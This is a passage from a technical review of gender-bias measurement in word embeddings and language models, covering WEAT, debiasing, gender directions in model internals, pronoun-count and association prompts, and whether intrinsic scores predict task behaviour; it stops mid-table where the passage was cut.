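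Not all of this remaining structure is stereotypical. The most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male ones included "rookie" and "training camp". An algorithm could separate many of these by topic, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had noted that words with the same gender leaning may be similar for good reasons. But Gonen and Goldberg's results show that the debiased vectors still contain gender information. A program that sorts résumés could still learn to favour words typical of men's applications without using any explicitly gendered word.

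Removing more directions doesn't solve the problem. In their June 2026 study, Kresin and colleagues also removed components cumulatively (the first, then the first two, and so on), and WEAT scores again changed irregularly. As more components were removed, the vectors moved further from their original positions, which was inevitable because each removed component adds to the distance. Words also kept fewer of their original nearest neighbours, which is better evidence of damage because it means that words' relations to one another changed. Kresin and colleagues found no number of components that was best for every embedding and every measure.

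### Whether the scores predict behaviour

A score that is sensitive to word choice could still be useful if it predicted how a system built on the embedding behaves. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this by making embeddings more or less biased. They either removed some stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text, or moved selected words closer together or further apart after training. They avoided removing a gender direction because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that this leaves the clusters of neighbours intact.

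For each embedding, they computed WEAT scores for career versus family, mathematics versus the arts, and science versus the arts. They then trained a system on top of the embedding and measured its bias in one of two tasks. The first was coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. Its test set, WinoBias, contains stereotyped and counter-stereotyped versions of sentences, such as one about a physician and a secretary. The second was hate speech detection in English and Spanish tweets, where bias meant a difference in performance between tweets aimed at women and other tweets. They measured the gaps in precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the system finds).

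If WEAT predicted bias in these tasks, the two scores should have risen and fallen together throughout. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues give scatterplots and verbal descriptions of the correlations, not coefficients:

- **Coreference in English.** The correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec, but there was no significant correlation with fastText.
- **Hate speech in English.** There was no overall relationship. For recall, a moderate positive correlation among embeddings altered after training cancelled out a moderate negative one among those with altered training text.
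- **Hate speech in Spanish.** There was no positive correlation for gender, and with fastText the correlation for precision was moderately negative.

The choice of embedding algorithm could reverse the bias. Before the embeddings were altered, precision in detecting English hate speech was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for those aimed at women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that WEAT should not be used to measure progress in debiasing.

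Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the intrinsic and extrinsic scores had measured different biases. For example, associating men with mathematics is different from associating them with the job of physician. They therefore took the WEAT words from each task's test data. For WinoBias, they used the stereotypically male and female occupations together with "he", "him", "she" and "her". They created 45 embeddings with different levels of bias and computed rank correlations between the two kinds of score for both word2vec and fastText.

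| Task | WEAT with words from the task | WEAT with the original lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference (WinoBias) | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech aimed at men or women | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

When the words matched, WEAT tracked bias in coreference closely. A second intrinsic measure, which trains a small classifier on the attribute words, correlated moderately with coreference bias (0.56 to 0.67). For hate speech, matching the words made little difference. Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks differ because coreference depends on which occupation goes with which pronoun, which is almost what WEAT measures. Whether a tweet is hateful depends on the whole message, and a hateful word doesn't always make it hate speech.

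The high correlations need a qualification, because Katô and Miyao altered the embeddings using an expanded version of the word lists they used for scoring. In the matched condition, they moved occupation words towards or away from gendered words, which would be expected to change both WEAT and the coreference results. In the unmatched condition, they moved words for topics like mathematics and the arts, which may have left the occupations largely alone. The study is good evidence that changing these particular associations changes coreference, but weaker evidence that WEAT could rank unaltered embeddings, which are likely to differ less.

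Even in the matched condition, at a WEAT score of zero, the gap in F1 between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences was still about 0.1. F1 combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. Katô and Miyao advise against replacing the coreference test with WEAT. The link between vectors and behaviour is also weak in recent language models, which are far more complicated than these systems.

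### Languages with grammatical gender

The original measures assume that a word's position along the gender direction reflects its meaning, but in languages such as Spanish and German it also reflects grammar. The word for "sun" is masculine in Spanish (*el sol*) and feminine in German (*die Sonne*), while the word for "moon" is the reverse. Articles and adjectives agree with the noun's gender, so feminine nouns appear near feminine word forms whatever they refer to, and embeddings are learned from these neighbouring words.

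McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, trained ten word2vec embeddings per language on film and television subtitles in English, Dutch, German and Spanish, then applied WEAT. The stereotype linking men with careers and women with family was significant in English and Dutch, which don't divide nouns into masculine and feminine as German and Spanish do. The average effect size was 1.6 in English and 1.0 in Dutch. The stereotype was not significant in German or Spanish. But when McCurdy and Serbetçi compared masculine with feminine nouns for objects in those two languages, the effect size was 1.9 in both, close to the maximum of 2, which means that the nouns were separated almost perfectly by grammatical gender.

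The career–family difference also depended on the nouns' grammatical gender. It disappeared in German and Spanish when only masculine nouns were compared, while in German it was larger among feminine nouns than in the full comparison. A German or Spanish WEAT score can therefore change with the grammatical gender of the chosen nouns, even if the topics stay the same.

Translating the English tests literally does not account for grammatical gender. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that almost all the science and arts nouns in an existing Spanish version were feminine, including *ciencia* (science) and *novela* (novel). They replaced many of them with words that have masculine and feminine forms, such as *científico* and *científica*, and included both forms. McCurdy and Serbetçi instead reduced every word in the training text to its base form, which removed most of the effect of grammatical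 gender. This also weakened the career–family association in English and German, so the correction may remove some of the bias researchers want to measure.

Direct bias has the same problem. A Spanish noun can have a large cosine with the gender direction because of its grammatical gender alone, and the formula counts this as bias because it takes the absolute value of the cosine. A higher score in Spanish than in English would therefore not show that the Spanish embedding contains stronger stereotypes.

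## Finding a gender direction inside a language model

To repeat the 2016 measurement on a language model, a researcher has to choose which of a word's many vectors to use, and the choice can change the result. The vectors differ by sentence and by layer, and a word split into several tokens has a vector for each token.

### Choosing a vector

Context matters because each word's vector also encodes some of the content of the surrounding sentence. *Profiling Bias in LLMs* (Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues, 2024) placed words on scales such as warmth and competence in twelve open models and checked the positions against a dictionary from social psychology. GPT-2's positions were much less accurate with sentences from Reddit than with other contexts, while BERT's were least accurate when the words had no context.

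Results also depend on which layer is measured. *It's How You Ask* (2026) trained classifiers to tell from a model's averaged vectors whether a message was signed with a typically female or male name. Accuracy was at chance before the first layer and peaked at 72 per cent in layer 5. Schuster and colleagues found that gender associations mostly kept the same direction throughout a model but sometimes reversed in the first and last layers. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) found that in models that process images, female associations peaked in the middle layers and faded before the output.

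When a model splits a word into pieces, researchers usually average the pieces' vectors. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last piece's vector can reflect the whole word, so using that one alone would also be reasonable. Some measures need one vector for a whole sentence, so researchers have to combine the vectors of all its tokens, which is called pooling.

### Testing whole sentences

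May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, first tried to apply WEAT to these models. Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each WEAT word into short templates with little meaning of their own, such as "This is Katie" and "Katie is here", then applies the WEAT formula to one vector per sentence. For GPT they used the last token's vector, for BERT the vector of a special marker at the start of the sentence, and for ELMo an average over the tokens, summed over the layers.

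These are some of the effect sizes for the sentence tests, with averaged GloVe vectors for comparison:

| Test | GloVe | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.74 | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.56 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

The test may be less sensitive in the newer models. None of their three scores in the first row was significant, but the second row makes it hard to believe that the stereotype had vanished. The effect size for the preference for flowers over insects also fell to about half of the GloVe value or less, even though this preference is harmless and very common, and no developer had a reason to remove it.

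Similar tests also gave conflicting results. A model that associates men with mathematics rather than the arts should also associate them with science rather than the arts. For BERT, the p-value was 0.00001 in the mathematics test and 0.14 in the science test, while for GPT the values were 0.89 and 0.0001. A test of whether women's names are associated with incompetence gave BERT an effect size of −0.81 for single words, 0.39 in the neutral templates and 1.17 in sentences about engineers.

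May and colleagues concluded that SEAT can detect bias but can't show its absence. They suggested that the templates might be less neutral to a model than they look, or that cosine similarity might be a poor measure for sentence vectors. Differences between templates could also shrink the effect size, because they add to the standard deviation in its denominator.

### Repeating the 2016 method

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, by Haozhe An and three colleagues, returned to single words and followed the original algorithm closely. It covered four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and Phi-3.5-mini.

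For each word in nine gender pairs, the researchers took 3,000 sentences from English Wikipedia and copied each one with the gendered word swapped for its counterpart. "She" and "he" therefore appear in the same 6,000 contexts, half of which originally contained "she" and half "he". Without the swap, the difference between the two vectors would also reflect differences in topic between Wikipedia sentences that mention women and those that mention men. The swap sometimes produces ungrammatical sentences, such as "they met his" from "they met her".

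The researchers then averaged the vectors over the pieces of a split word, over repeated uses in one sentence, and over the 6,000 contexts to get one vector per word, as in a static embedding. They do not state which layer the vectors came from, so someone who followed every other step could still get a different gender direction.

PCA on the centred pairs gave a first component that explained between 32 and 42 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. Nine centred pairs span at most nine dimensions, so if the differences within pairs were perpendicular to each other and equal in length, each component would explain 11 per cent. The first component is well above that in every model, but below Responsibly's threshold of 50 per cent, so the toolkit would reject it for all four models.

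To check the direction, An and colleagues used 470 American first names, from almost exclusively male to almost exclusively female. They inserted every name into the same 240 Wikipedia sentences and averaged its vectors. One classifier then predicted the name's usual gender from the whole vector, and another from a single number, its dot product with the gender direction. If the direction captures gender well, the second classifier should do about as well as the first. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression in per cent, averaged over five random splits of the names:

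| Model | Whole vector | Gender direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.5 | 75.2 | 47.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.0 | 67.8 | 55.2 |
| OLMo 7B | 76.6 | 80.6 | 56.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7 | 70.6 | 55.6 |

In all four models, the gender direction did better than always guessing "female", which would be right for about 54 per cent of the names, so it carries information. In OLMo and Phi, it also did better than the whole vector. A likely reason is that the whole vector has thousands of entries and the classifier had only about 330 names to learn from, so it could easily pick up accidental patterns.

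Mistral is the weaker case. Its accuracy dropped by six points, and its first two components together seemed to capture gender better than the first alone. The researchers tried averaging the two components, but accuracy fell to 52 per cent. Averaging isn't a fair test of two dimensions, because PCA leaves the sign of each component open, so it could as easily have subtracted the second component from the first. Giving the classifier both component values would have avoided the problem.

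A name's position along the direction also depends on context. The researchers used prompts of the form "Dakota is a nurse. Is Dakota male or female?" Because these models process text from left to right, only the vector for the second "Dakota" can reflect the occupation. Compared with prompts that used the neutral word "person", this vector moved towards the female end for occupations like "nurse" and towards the male end for occupations like "comedian". The probability of the answer "female" shifted in the same way. The vectors for ambiguous names moved more than those for strongly female or male names.

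When a name is ambiguous, an accurate guesser would also make this shift, since most nurses are women. The guess becomes a problem if it affects a task in which gender should not matter.

### From the direction to behaviour

An and colleagues tested such a task, predicting a person's occupation from a short biography. The biographies covered 28 occupations, with 135 women and 135 men in each. The researchers removed names and gendered pronouns and inserted each of the 470 names into every text. In one example, Llama predicted that a writer of religious books for sports fans was a pastor when the name was Luis or Logan, but a journalist when it was Alejandra or Khadijah.

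For each occupation, they computed two correlations across the names. The bias coefficient is the correlation between the percentage of people with a name who are women and how often the model recognises the occupation. In Llama, it was 0.68 for dietitians and −0.55 for pastors, so the model tended to recognise dietitians more often and pastors less often when the name was more female. The internal coefficient is the correlation between the name's position along the gender direction and the probability of the correct occupation.

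If the gender direction reveals biased behaviour, occupations with a high internal coefficient should also have a high bias coefficient. The rank correlation between the two was 0.61 in Llama, 0.76 in Mistral, 0.86 in OLMo and 0.90 in Phi. These values are high, but the researchers call the correlation limited because the two coefficients disagreed for some occupations. The internal coefficient did not reflect the bias for "nurse" and "journalist", and it wrongly indicated bias for "physician" and "accountant".

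Another reason for caution is that a correlation coefficient measures how consistently two things vary together, not by how much. If accuracy rose evenly from 80 per cent for the most male names to 81 per cent for the most female, the bias coefficient would be 1, the same as for an even rise from 40 to 90. The two coefficients are also related by design, because a name's position along the gender direction closely follows the percentage of people with that name who are women. Both therefore largely describe how the model responds to female names. For example, Mistral's gender direction was the least accurate on names but tracked behaviour better than Llama's.

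Changing the vectors inside a model gives better evidence that it uses a gender direction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) computed a gender direction at each layer as the difference between the model's average vectors for texts about men and texts about women. They computed a race direction the same way. While the model screened résumés, they set each vector's component along these directions to the midpoint between the two groups.

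The 2016 method sets this component to zero instead. If the averages for the two groups are 6 and 10, the midpoint is 8, and zero is far outside the range of values the model normally computes. In preliminary tests, setting the component to zero left some models unable to give valid answers.

Before the change, realistic details such as a company description produced differences of up to 12 per cent in interview rates, favouring women and Black candidates. Afterwards, the differences were usually below 1 per cent and always below 2.5 per cent. The directions came from a separate set of artificial texts, so they were not tailored to these résumés.

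In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) varied the user's gender and measured where a language model's vectors fell along a direction for expertise. They built this direction from statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and their opposites. Adding the direction to the vectors of Gemma 2 2B raised its hiring rate from 50 to 75 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25 per cent.

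They conclude that demographic details, including gender, shift a model's internal estimate of expertise even when the reading level of its answers stays the same. The evidence for gender is weak because the caption to their main comparison reports no significant differences between gender groups. Any hidden difference would have to come from individual occupations.

### Explicit cues and grammatical gender

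A contextual embedding should reflect what the sentence states about a person. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) tested whether this holds in a BERT model they trained from scratch on 508 Dutch books. They used a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that finds a boundary between two groups, to separate the final-layer vectors of female words from those of male words. The gender direction is perpendicular to this boundary. They then checked the vector of the occupation word in sentences like "The woman is a plumber" and counted it as correct if it lay on the side of the boundary that matched the subject's gender.

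This was true of 82.5 per cent of stereotypical sentences and 43.7 per cent of anti-stereotypical ones. Many Dutch words for occupations have an unmarked form, which can refer to anyone, and a form with a female ending. In anti-stereotypical sentences about women, the female forms were correct 83 per cent of the time and the unmarked forms only 9 per cent.

The explicit cue to the subject's gender made little difference to the unmarked forms. For mostly male occupations, the word fell on the female side in 7 per cent of sentences about men and 9 per cent of sentences about women. For mostly female occupations, the figure was 60 per cent with either subject. These results fit a stereotype for each occupation better than the male default that Klein and colleagues describe.

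The exact percentages depend on treating zero as the boundary, even though the classifier has its own offset. In a small model called GPT-Neo, Schuster and colleagues found that words fell on the correct side of the competence scale 33 per cent of the time with a boundary at zero, but 71 per cent of the time after they subtracted the mean. A different boundary would change the Dutch percentages, but it is unlikely to explain why the subject made so little difference among the mostly female occupations.

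The result also doesn't show that the model has lost the information. "Woman" has its own vector in the same sentence, and the model could use that vector in a task. Klein and colleagues did not test the model on any task, and it is far smaller than a modern chatbot.

They also found that no single entry of the 768-number vectors was essential. The best entry alone classified about 77 per cent of words correctly, but accuracy stayed above 92 per cent without it. They take this as evidence that gender does not lie along a single direction. However, a single direction can involve every entry, just as a diagonal line on a map runs both north and east, so this test can't rule one out.

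In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) tried to separate grammatical gender from meaning in Spanish and French. They collected about 6,000 nouns for objects in each language, half masculine and half feminine, and estimated a grammatical gender direction from the nouns' final-layer vectors. Removing this direction should bring the vectors for masculine and feminine objects closer together but keep pairs such as *actor* and *actriz* apart.

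The simplest estimate, the difference between the average masculine and average feminine noun, worked best overall. It closed 93 per cent of the gap between the objects and preserved 82 per cent of the gap between the occupation words. An SVM closed 77 per cent and preserved 80 per cent. Linear discriminant analysis, another way of separating two groups, closed only 44 per cent but preserved 87 per cent.

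Xiao and Li also conclude that fixed templates are better contexts than Wikipedia sentences. With the simple, unweighted difference, templates closed slightly more of the gap between objects in all six combinations of language and model. But on the score that combines both goals, Wikipedia sentences did better in three of the six. The choice of estimator affected the results much more than the choice of context.

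### Text embedding models and closed models

A text embedding model returns one vector for a word or passage, mainly for search and classification. The early measures are easy to apply because the developer has usually already chosen the layer and the pooling. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models, including services from OpenAI, Amazon and Cohere. It measured how much closer each occupation was to "woman" than to "man", and to "girl" than to "boy".

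Most models placed "nurse" towards the female end and leadership roles towards the male end, but there were many exceptions. OpenAI's model associated "CEO" more with the female words. Cohere's placed "lawyer" and "accountant" closer to "girl" than to "boy", but closer to "man" than to "woman". "Sheriff" was among the most female occupations in a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, though the version tested was made for Chinese text.

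Llama 2 70B leaned female for every occupation, and "construction worker" had one of the highest female scores. This probably doesn't reflect a stereotype about construction workers. Every occupation will appear female if the vector for "woman" happens to be closer to words in general than the vector for "man" is. Comparing occupations with each other within the model would remove this shift.

The sizes of the scores are also hard to compare between models. They ranged from about −0.02 to 0.02 in Voyage AI's model and from −0.2 to 0.5 in one based on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. Rakivnenko and colleagues conclude that Voyage AI's model is less biased, but its vectors may lie in a narrower cone, which would make all differences between words small. Dividing each score by the typical difference between unrelated words would make the comparison fairer.

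A company's embedding service does not give access to its chatbot. OpenAI's embedding model, for example, is separate from GPT-4o, so a gender direction in one does not describe the other. Outside researchers can't collect a closed chatbot's vectors for "she" and "he", compare its layers, or remove a direction to see whether its decisions change. Karvonen and Marks could therefore measure only the hiring decisions of GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while they could also edit the vectors of open models from the Gemma and Mistral families.

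## Scoring gender associations from the text a model writes

Researchers can still collect a closed chatbot's answers. Some train new word vectors on those answers, some ask the model to pair words with names, and some count the pronouns it writes for each occupation. Each approach replaces part of the 2016 measure.

### Training new word vectors on the output

Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, stayed closest to the original method. They gave 5,015 prompts to 12 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3, and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model, about 3 million texts in total. They then trained a separate word2vec embedding on each model's texts, representing each word as 50 numbers.

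These are static embeddings, so the 2016 formulas apply to them directly. For the gender direction, Smith and colleagues averaged the differences within ten word pairs instead of using PCA:

g = (1/|P|) Σ (w₁ − w₂), summed over the pairs (w₁, w₂) in P

When the pairs largely agree, averaging gives almost the same line as a centred PCA. It also gives the line a direction. The male word comes first in each pair, so a positive cosine means a male association. However, an average can be computed even when the pairs disagree, and unlike PCA, it provides no share of variance that would reveal the disagreement. The printed list also pairs "man" with "women", so that pair differs in number as well as gender.

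The researchers then computed direct bias over 50 neutral words. The method still uses the seed pairs, the neutral list and cosine similarity, but its vectors describe the text the model wrote rather than the model's internals.

Smith and colleagues report that all the models had relatively similar levels of gender bias on this score. Yet they write in the introduction that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 show "a stronger tendency toward gender and racial bias". The racial scores support this, as both models were among the highest, but the direct bias scores for gender do not.

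The claim about gender seems to rest on a second calculation, the average of the signed cosines. On this average, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 leaned female, the human texts leaned male, and Gemma-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to zero. Opposite leanings cancel out in this average, so a model near zero may still have strong stereotypes, and calling it "balanced" is premature. Smith and colleagues also interpret the female lean as a tendency towards feminist viewpoints, but a word's closeness to "she" doesn't show what viewpoint a text expresses.

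The scores also depend on several things other than bias:

- **Prompts.** If one prompt asks for a story about a nurse called Mary, every model will write "nurse" near "she" 50 times. All the models received the same prompts, which may be part of the reason why their gender scores were similar. The human texts answered only 15 of the prompts, so they also differ from the models' texts in topic.
- **Sampling.** Gemma-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the two "balanced" models, were the only ones that ran at a temperature of 1.0. The other ten ran at 0.7. A higher temperature makes the text more varied, which could weaken associations between words.
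- **Length and style.** GPT-4's answers had a limit of 250 tokens, compared with 512 for most of the others. Its lexical diversity score was 6.1, against 1.4 for the larger Llama 3 model. Both affect the contexts from which word2vec learns.

Comparing with older embeddings would also be misleading. In 50 dimensions, a random vector has an average absolute cosine of about 0.11 with any fixed direction, so the 0.08 that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in the Google News vectors would be below chance here.

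### Asking the model to pair words

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, turned the Implicit Association Test into a prompt. In the version about careers, the model receives two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words about home and work. Its task is to write one of the names after each word. The score is

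bias = N(Julia, home) / [N(Julia, home) + N(Julia, work)] + N(Ben, work) / [N(Ben, home) + N(Ben, work)] − 1

where N(Julia, home) is the number of home words that the model paired with Julia. A score of 1 means a complete match with the stereotype, 0 means no association and −1 means a complete reversal.

The formula printed in the 2024 preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* doesn't match the worked example beside it. Suppose there are seven home words and seven work words, and the model gives Julia three of the home words and Ben six of the work words. Julia then has four words in total and Ben has ten, so the formula gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. The preprint's example instead divides by the length of each word list, which gives 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. Apsel and Jones (2026) reran the test on newer models in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces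 Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, and they define the score in this second way. This definition is safer because a model that gives every word to Ben scores 0, whereas the printed formula would divide by zero.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca-7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. The test covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models associated women with home, the humanities and words for powerlessness, and all eight associated science with boys. The larger models tended to have higher bias scores.

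In one of GPT-4's answers, five of the seven subjects paired with "girl" were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven paired with "boy" were in science and mathematics. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. Bai and colleagues describe this as GPT-4 being 250 per cent more likely to associate science with boys, but five is 2.5 times two, or 150 per cent more.

GPT-4 had looked almost unbiased on tests that ask about stereotypes openly. When a question gave too little information to tell which person fitted a description, it correctly said so 98 per cent of the time. The pairing test doesn't allow that answer, which makes it more sensitive but also harder to interpret. A model can complete the task by giving all the home words to one name and all the work words to the other. Every answer then scores either 1 or −1, and a slight preference for the stereotyped arrangement could produce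 an average close to 1. In that case the score measures how consistently the model chooses one arrangement, not how strong the association is.

This test is the closest to WEAT of the 2016 measures. It keeps WEAT's two groups, two lists of attribute words and signed score, but replaces cosines with the model's choices. It needs neither a gender direction nor a list of neutral words, and a score of zero has a clearer meaning than a cosine of zero. But researchers have to name the stereotype in advance, so they can't use the test to discover an unexpected one.

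*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used the same prompt but replaced the names with "cisgender" and "transgender". It tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. In most cases the models paired more of the negative words with "transgender", although they showed no bias when asked openly.

### From pairings to decisions

Bai and colleagues also tested whether models make decisions that follow the same stereotypes. In one prompt, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then suggests which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. GPT-4 tended to assign the wedding workshop to Julia and the management workshop to Ben. Across all the stereotypes, the decisions were also biased, but less strongly than the pairings.

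To connect the two, the 2024 preprint gave GPT-4 both tasks in a single prompt. An increase of one point in the pairing score, from no association to a complete stereotype, multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68. That would raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 73 per cent. This probably overstates the link, because GPT-4's own pairings were in its context when it made the decision, and it may simply have continued the pattern.

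The pairing scores also correlated with scores from embedding vectors, at 0.36 for single prompts and 0.72 for category averages. The vectors came from text-embedding-3-small, a separate OpenAI model, so the correlation is evidence only that two OpenAI models have similar associations.

The form of the decision also mattered. When GPT-4 judged one person at a time with a yes or no, it approved of women studying science 91 per cent of the time and the humanities 100 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues consider comparisons between two people more revealing. But these comparisons are a kind of forced choice, and users may ask a chatbot about one person more often than they ask it to divide two roles between a woman and a man.

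Settings can change the result without any change to the model's weights. Apsel and Jones ran 15 of the stereotypes, three of them about gender, with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. These are the average scores:

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
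| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first row compares two different OpenAI models, so the Claude comparison is clearer evidence. Claude's score fell by more than two-thirds when the researchers turned on reasoning.

A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a weaker association. Apsel and Jones repeated the experiment with words such as "cause", which is neutral in itself but tends to occur near unpleasant words. Reasoning didn't lower the scores for these words, which suggests that it doesn't weaken learned associations in general. The scores for social stereotypes may have fallen because the model detected the stereotype while reasoning and changed its answer, although the association remained.

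### Counting pronouns

The simplest method is to mention an occupation without a gender and count the pronouns in the continuation. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, did this for 22 models as one of seven parts of an overall index. Their prompts have the form "My friend is a doctor" and cover 80 occupations, half of them male-dominated and half female-dominated. They sampled several continuations of each prompt and sorted the pronouns into groups: "he", "she", "they" and eight sets of neopronouns, such as "xe" and "ze". The score for occupations is

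1 − (1/M) Σ Σ (O_mg − 1/G)², summed over M prompts and G pronoun groups

Here O_mg is the share of group g in the answers to prompt m. The score falls as the shares move away from an equal split among the groups.

The method keeps the list of occupations that should be neutral, but it counts male and female references in the model's text instead of using a gender direction. The neutral result is an equal split rather than a cosine of zero. The method therefore needs no vectors, and it measures stereotyped output directly.

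However, choosing an equal split has odd consequences. Shan and colleagues leave "they" out of the score because models use it so often, which leaves ten groups. A model that uses a single pronoun for each occupation scores 1 − (1 − 1/10) = 0.1. One that divides its answers evenly between "she" and "he" scores 1 − (1/2 − 1/10) = 0.6. None of the models produced a neopronoun unprompted, so 0.6 was the highest score they could get. Because "they" is left out, a model that writes "they" in nine answers and "he" in one would also get the lowest score, although "they" suits a friend of unknown gender.

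Like direct bias, the formula can give the same score to a model that stereotypes each occupation and a model that defaults to one gender. A model that always makes nurses women and engineers men scores 0.1, and so does a model that makes everyone a woman.

The pronoun shares are more informative than the score, but they don't fully distinguish these cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, tested in May 2025, wrote "she" 72 per cent of the time, "he" 26 per cent and "they" 2 per cent. It could have reached 72 per cent by using "she" equally often for every occupation, or by using it for all the female-dominated occupations and 44 per cent of the male-dominated ones. Shan and colleagues suggest that such results reflect overcorrection of an earlier male bias. That is plausible, but testing it requires the shares for each occupation and a comparison of successive models.

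The overall index hides even more because it averages the occupation score with measures of sentiment, toxicity, accuracy in mathematics and other behaviour. Claude 4 Sonnet was the most accurate at continuing with the pronouns in a prompt, but did poorly on stereotypes about hobbies and personality. A model can therefore score well on average and still show the kind of bias that the 2016 measure was meant to detect.

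### Short tests and realistic tasks

Prompts like "My friend is a doctor" are convenient, but few people ask a chatbot to continue them. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) tested whether gender bias measured with short, artificial prompts predicts gender bias in longer texts. They call the short prompts "trick tests" and the alternative RUTEd evaluations, for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects".

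Their short test gives the model an occupation and the word "is", as in "accountant is", and adds up the probabilities of 11 male and 11 female next words. The realistic tasks are a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the occupation, a description of a fictional user of a product, and a simple paragraph for someone learning English. All of them use the same 40 occupations. The researchers collected 30 or 64 texts for each task and occupation, depending on the model, and classified each as male or female by the majority of its pronouns.

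They computed three scores from the share of male results (p_m) and female results (p_f) for each occupation:

- **Neutrality** is the average of |p_m − p_f|, the distance from an equal split.
- **Skew** is the average of p_m − p_f, which shows an overall lean towards men or women.
- **Stereotype** is the average difference between the shares that match and contradict the occupation's majority gender.

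Together, these scores separate the cases that the inclusivity index does not distinguish. Suppose there are only two occupations, nurse and engineer. A model that always makes the nurse a woman and the engineer a man has a neutrality score of 1, a skew of 0 and a stereotype score of 1. A model that always makes both women also has a neutrality score of 1, but its skew is −1 and its stereotype score is 0.

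The study included nine models, but GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B did not provide the probabilities for the short test. That left three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM, an older Google model. The April 2025 workshop version of *Bias in Language Models* gives these rank correlations between the short test and each realistic task:

| Task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
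| User descriptions | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant. But with seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The wide variation in the correlations, even in sign, matters more, because someone who relied on the short test would not know whether a low score was a good sign for a particular task.

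In an earlier version of the study (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024), the Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) was the least biased of the three Llama 2 models on all three short tests. Across the nine combinations of task and score, it was the least biased only twice. Picking one of the three models at random would identify the least biased one about three times in nine.

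One possible reason for the mismatch is that "accountant is" is rarely followed by a pronoun. The researchers rescaled the male and female probabilities to add up to one, so probabilities of 0.0002 for the male words and 0.0001 for the female words would become 67 and 33 per cent. The score would then depend on words the model almost never writes at that point. *Guilt by Association* avoided this problem by using base models, whereas Lum and colleagues used versions trained to follow instructions.

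The prompts for the realistic tasks came from the researchers, not from records of what users ask, and wording can matter. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Unmasking Style Sensitivity*, found that changing the formality of a test's input significantly affected bias scores. Lum and colleagues also did not measure how the stories affect the children who hear them. Scores on the realistic tasks were largely uncorrelated with one another, so the developer of a storytelling app could not learn much about the app's stories from a low score on user descriptions.

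## Comparing one model generation with the next

The suggestion that developers have overcorrected an earlier male bias is about change, so testing it requires comparing model generations. The comparison needs to separate two quantities that many scores combine. Default gender is how often a model makes a person a woman when the prompt gives no gender, averaged across occupations. Occupational stereotyping is how much that rate differs between occupations, such as how much higher it is for nurses than for engineers.

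### Default gender and stereotyping

Suppose a model makes nurses women in 90 per cent of its stories, teachers in 60 per cent and engineers in 20 per cent. The odds of a woman are the share of women divided by the share of men, so 90 per cent corresponds to odds of 9. Now suppose that the next model triples the odds for every occupation:

| Occupation | Older model | Odds | Newer model | Odds |
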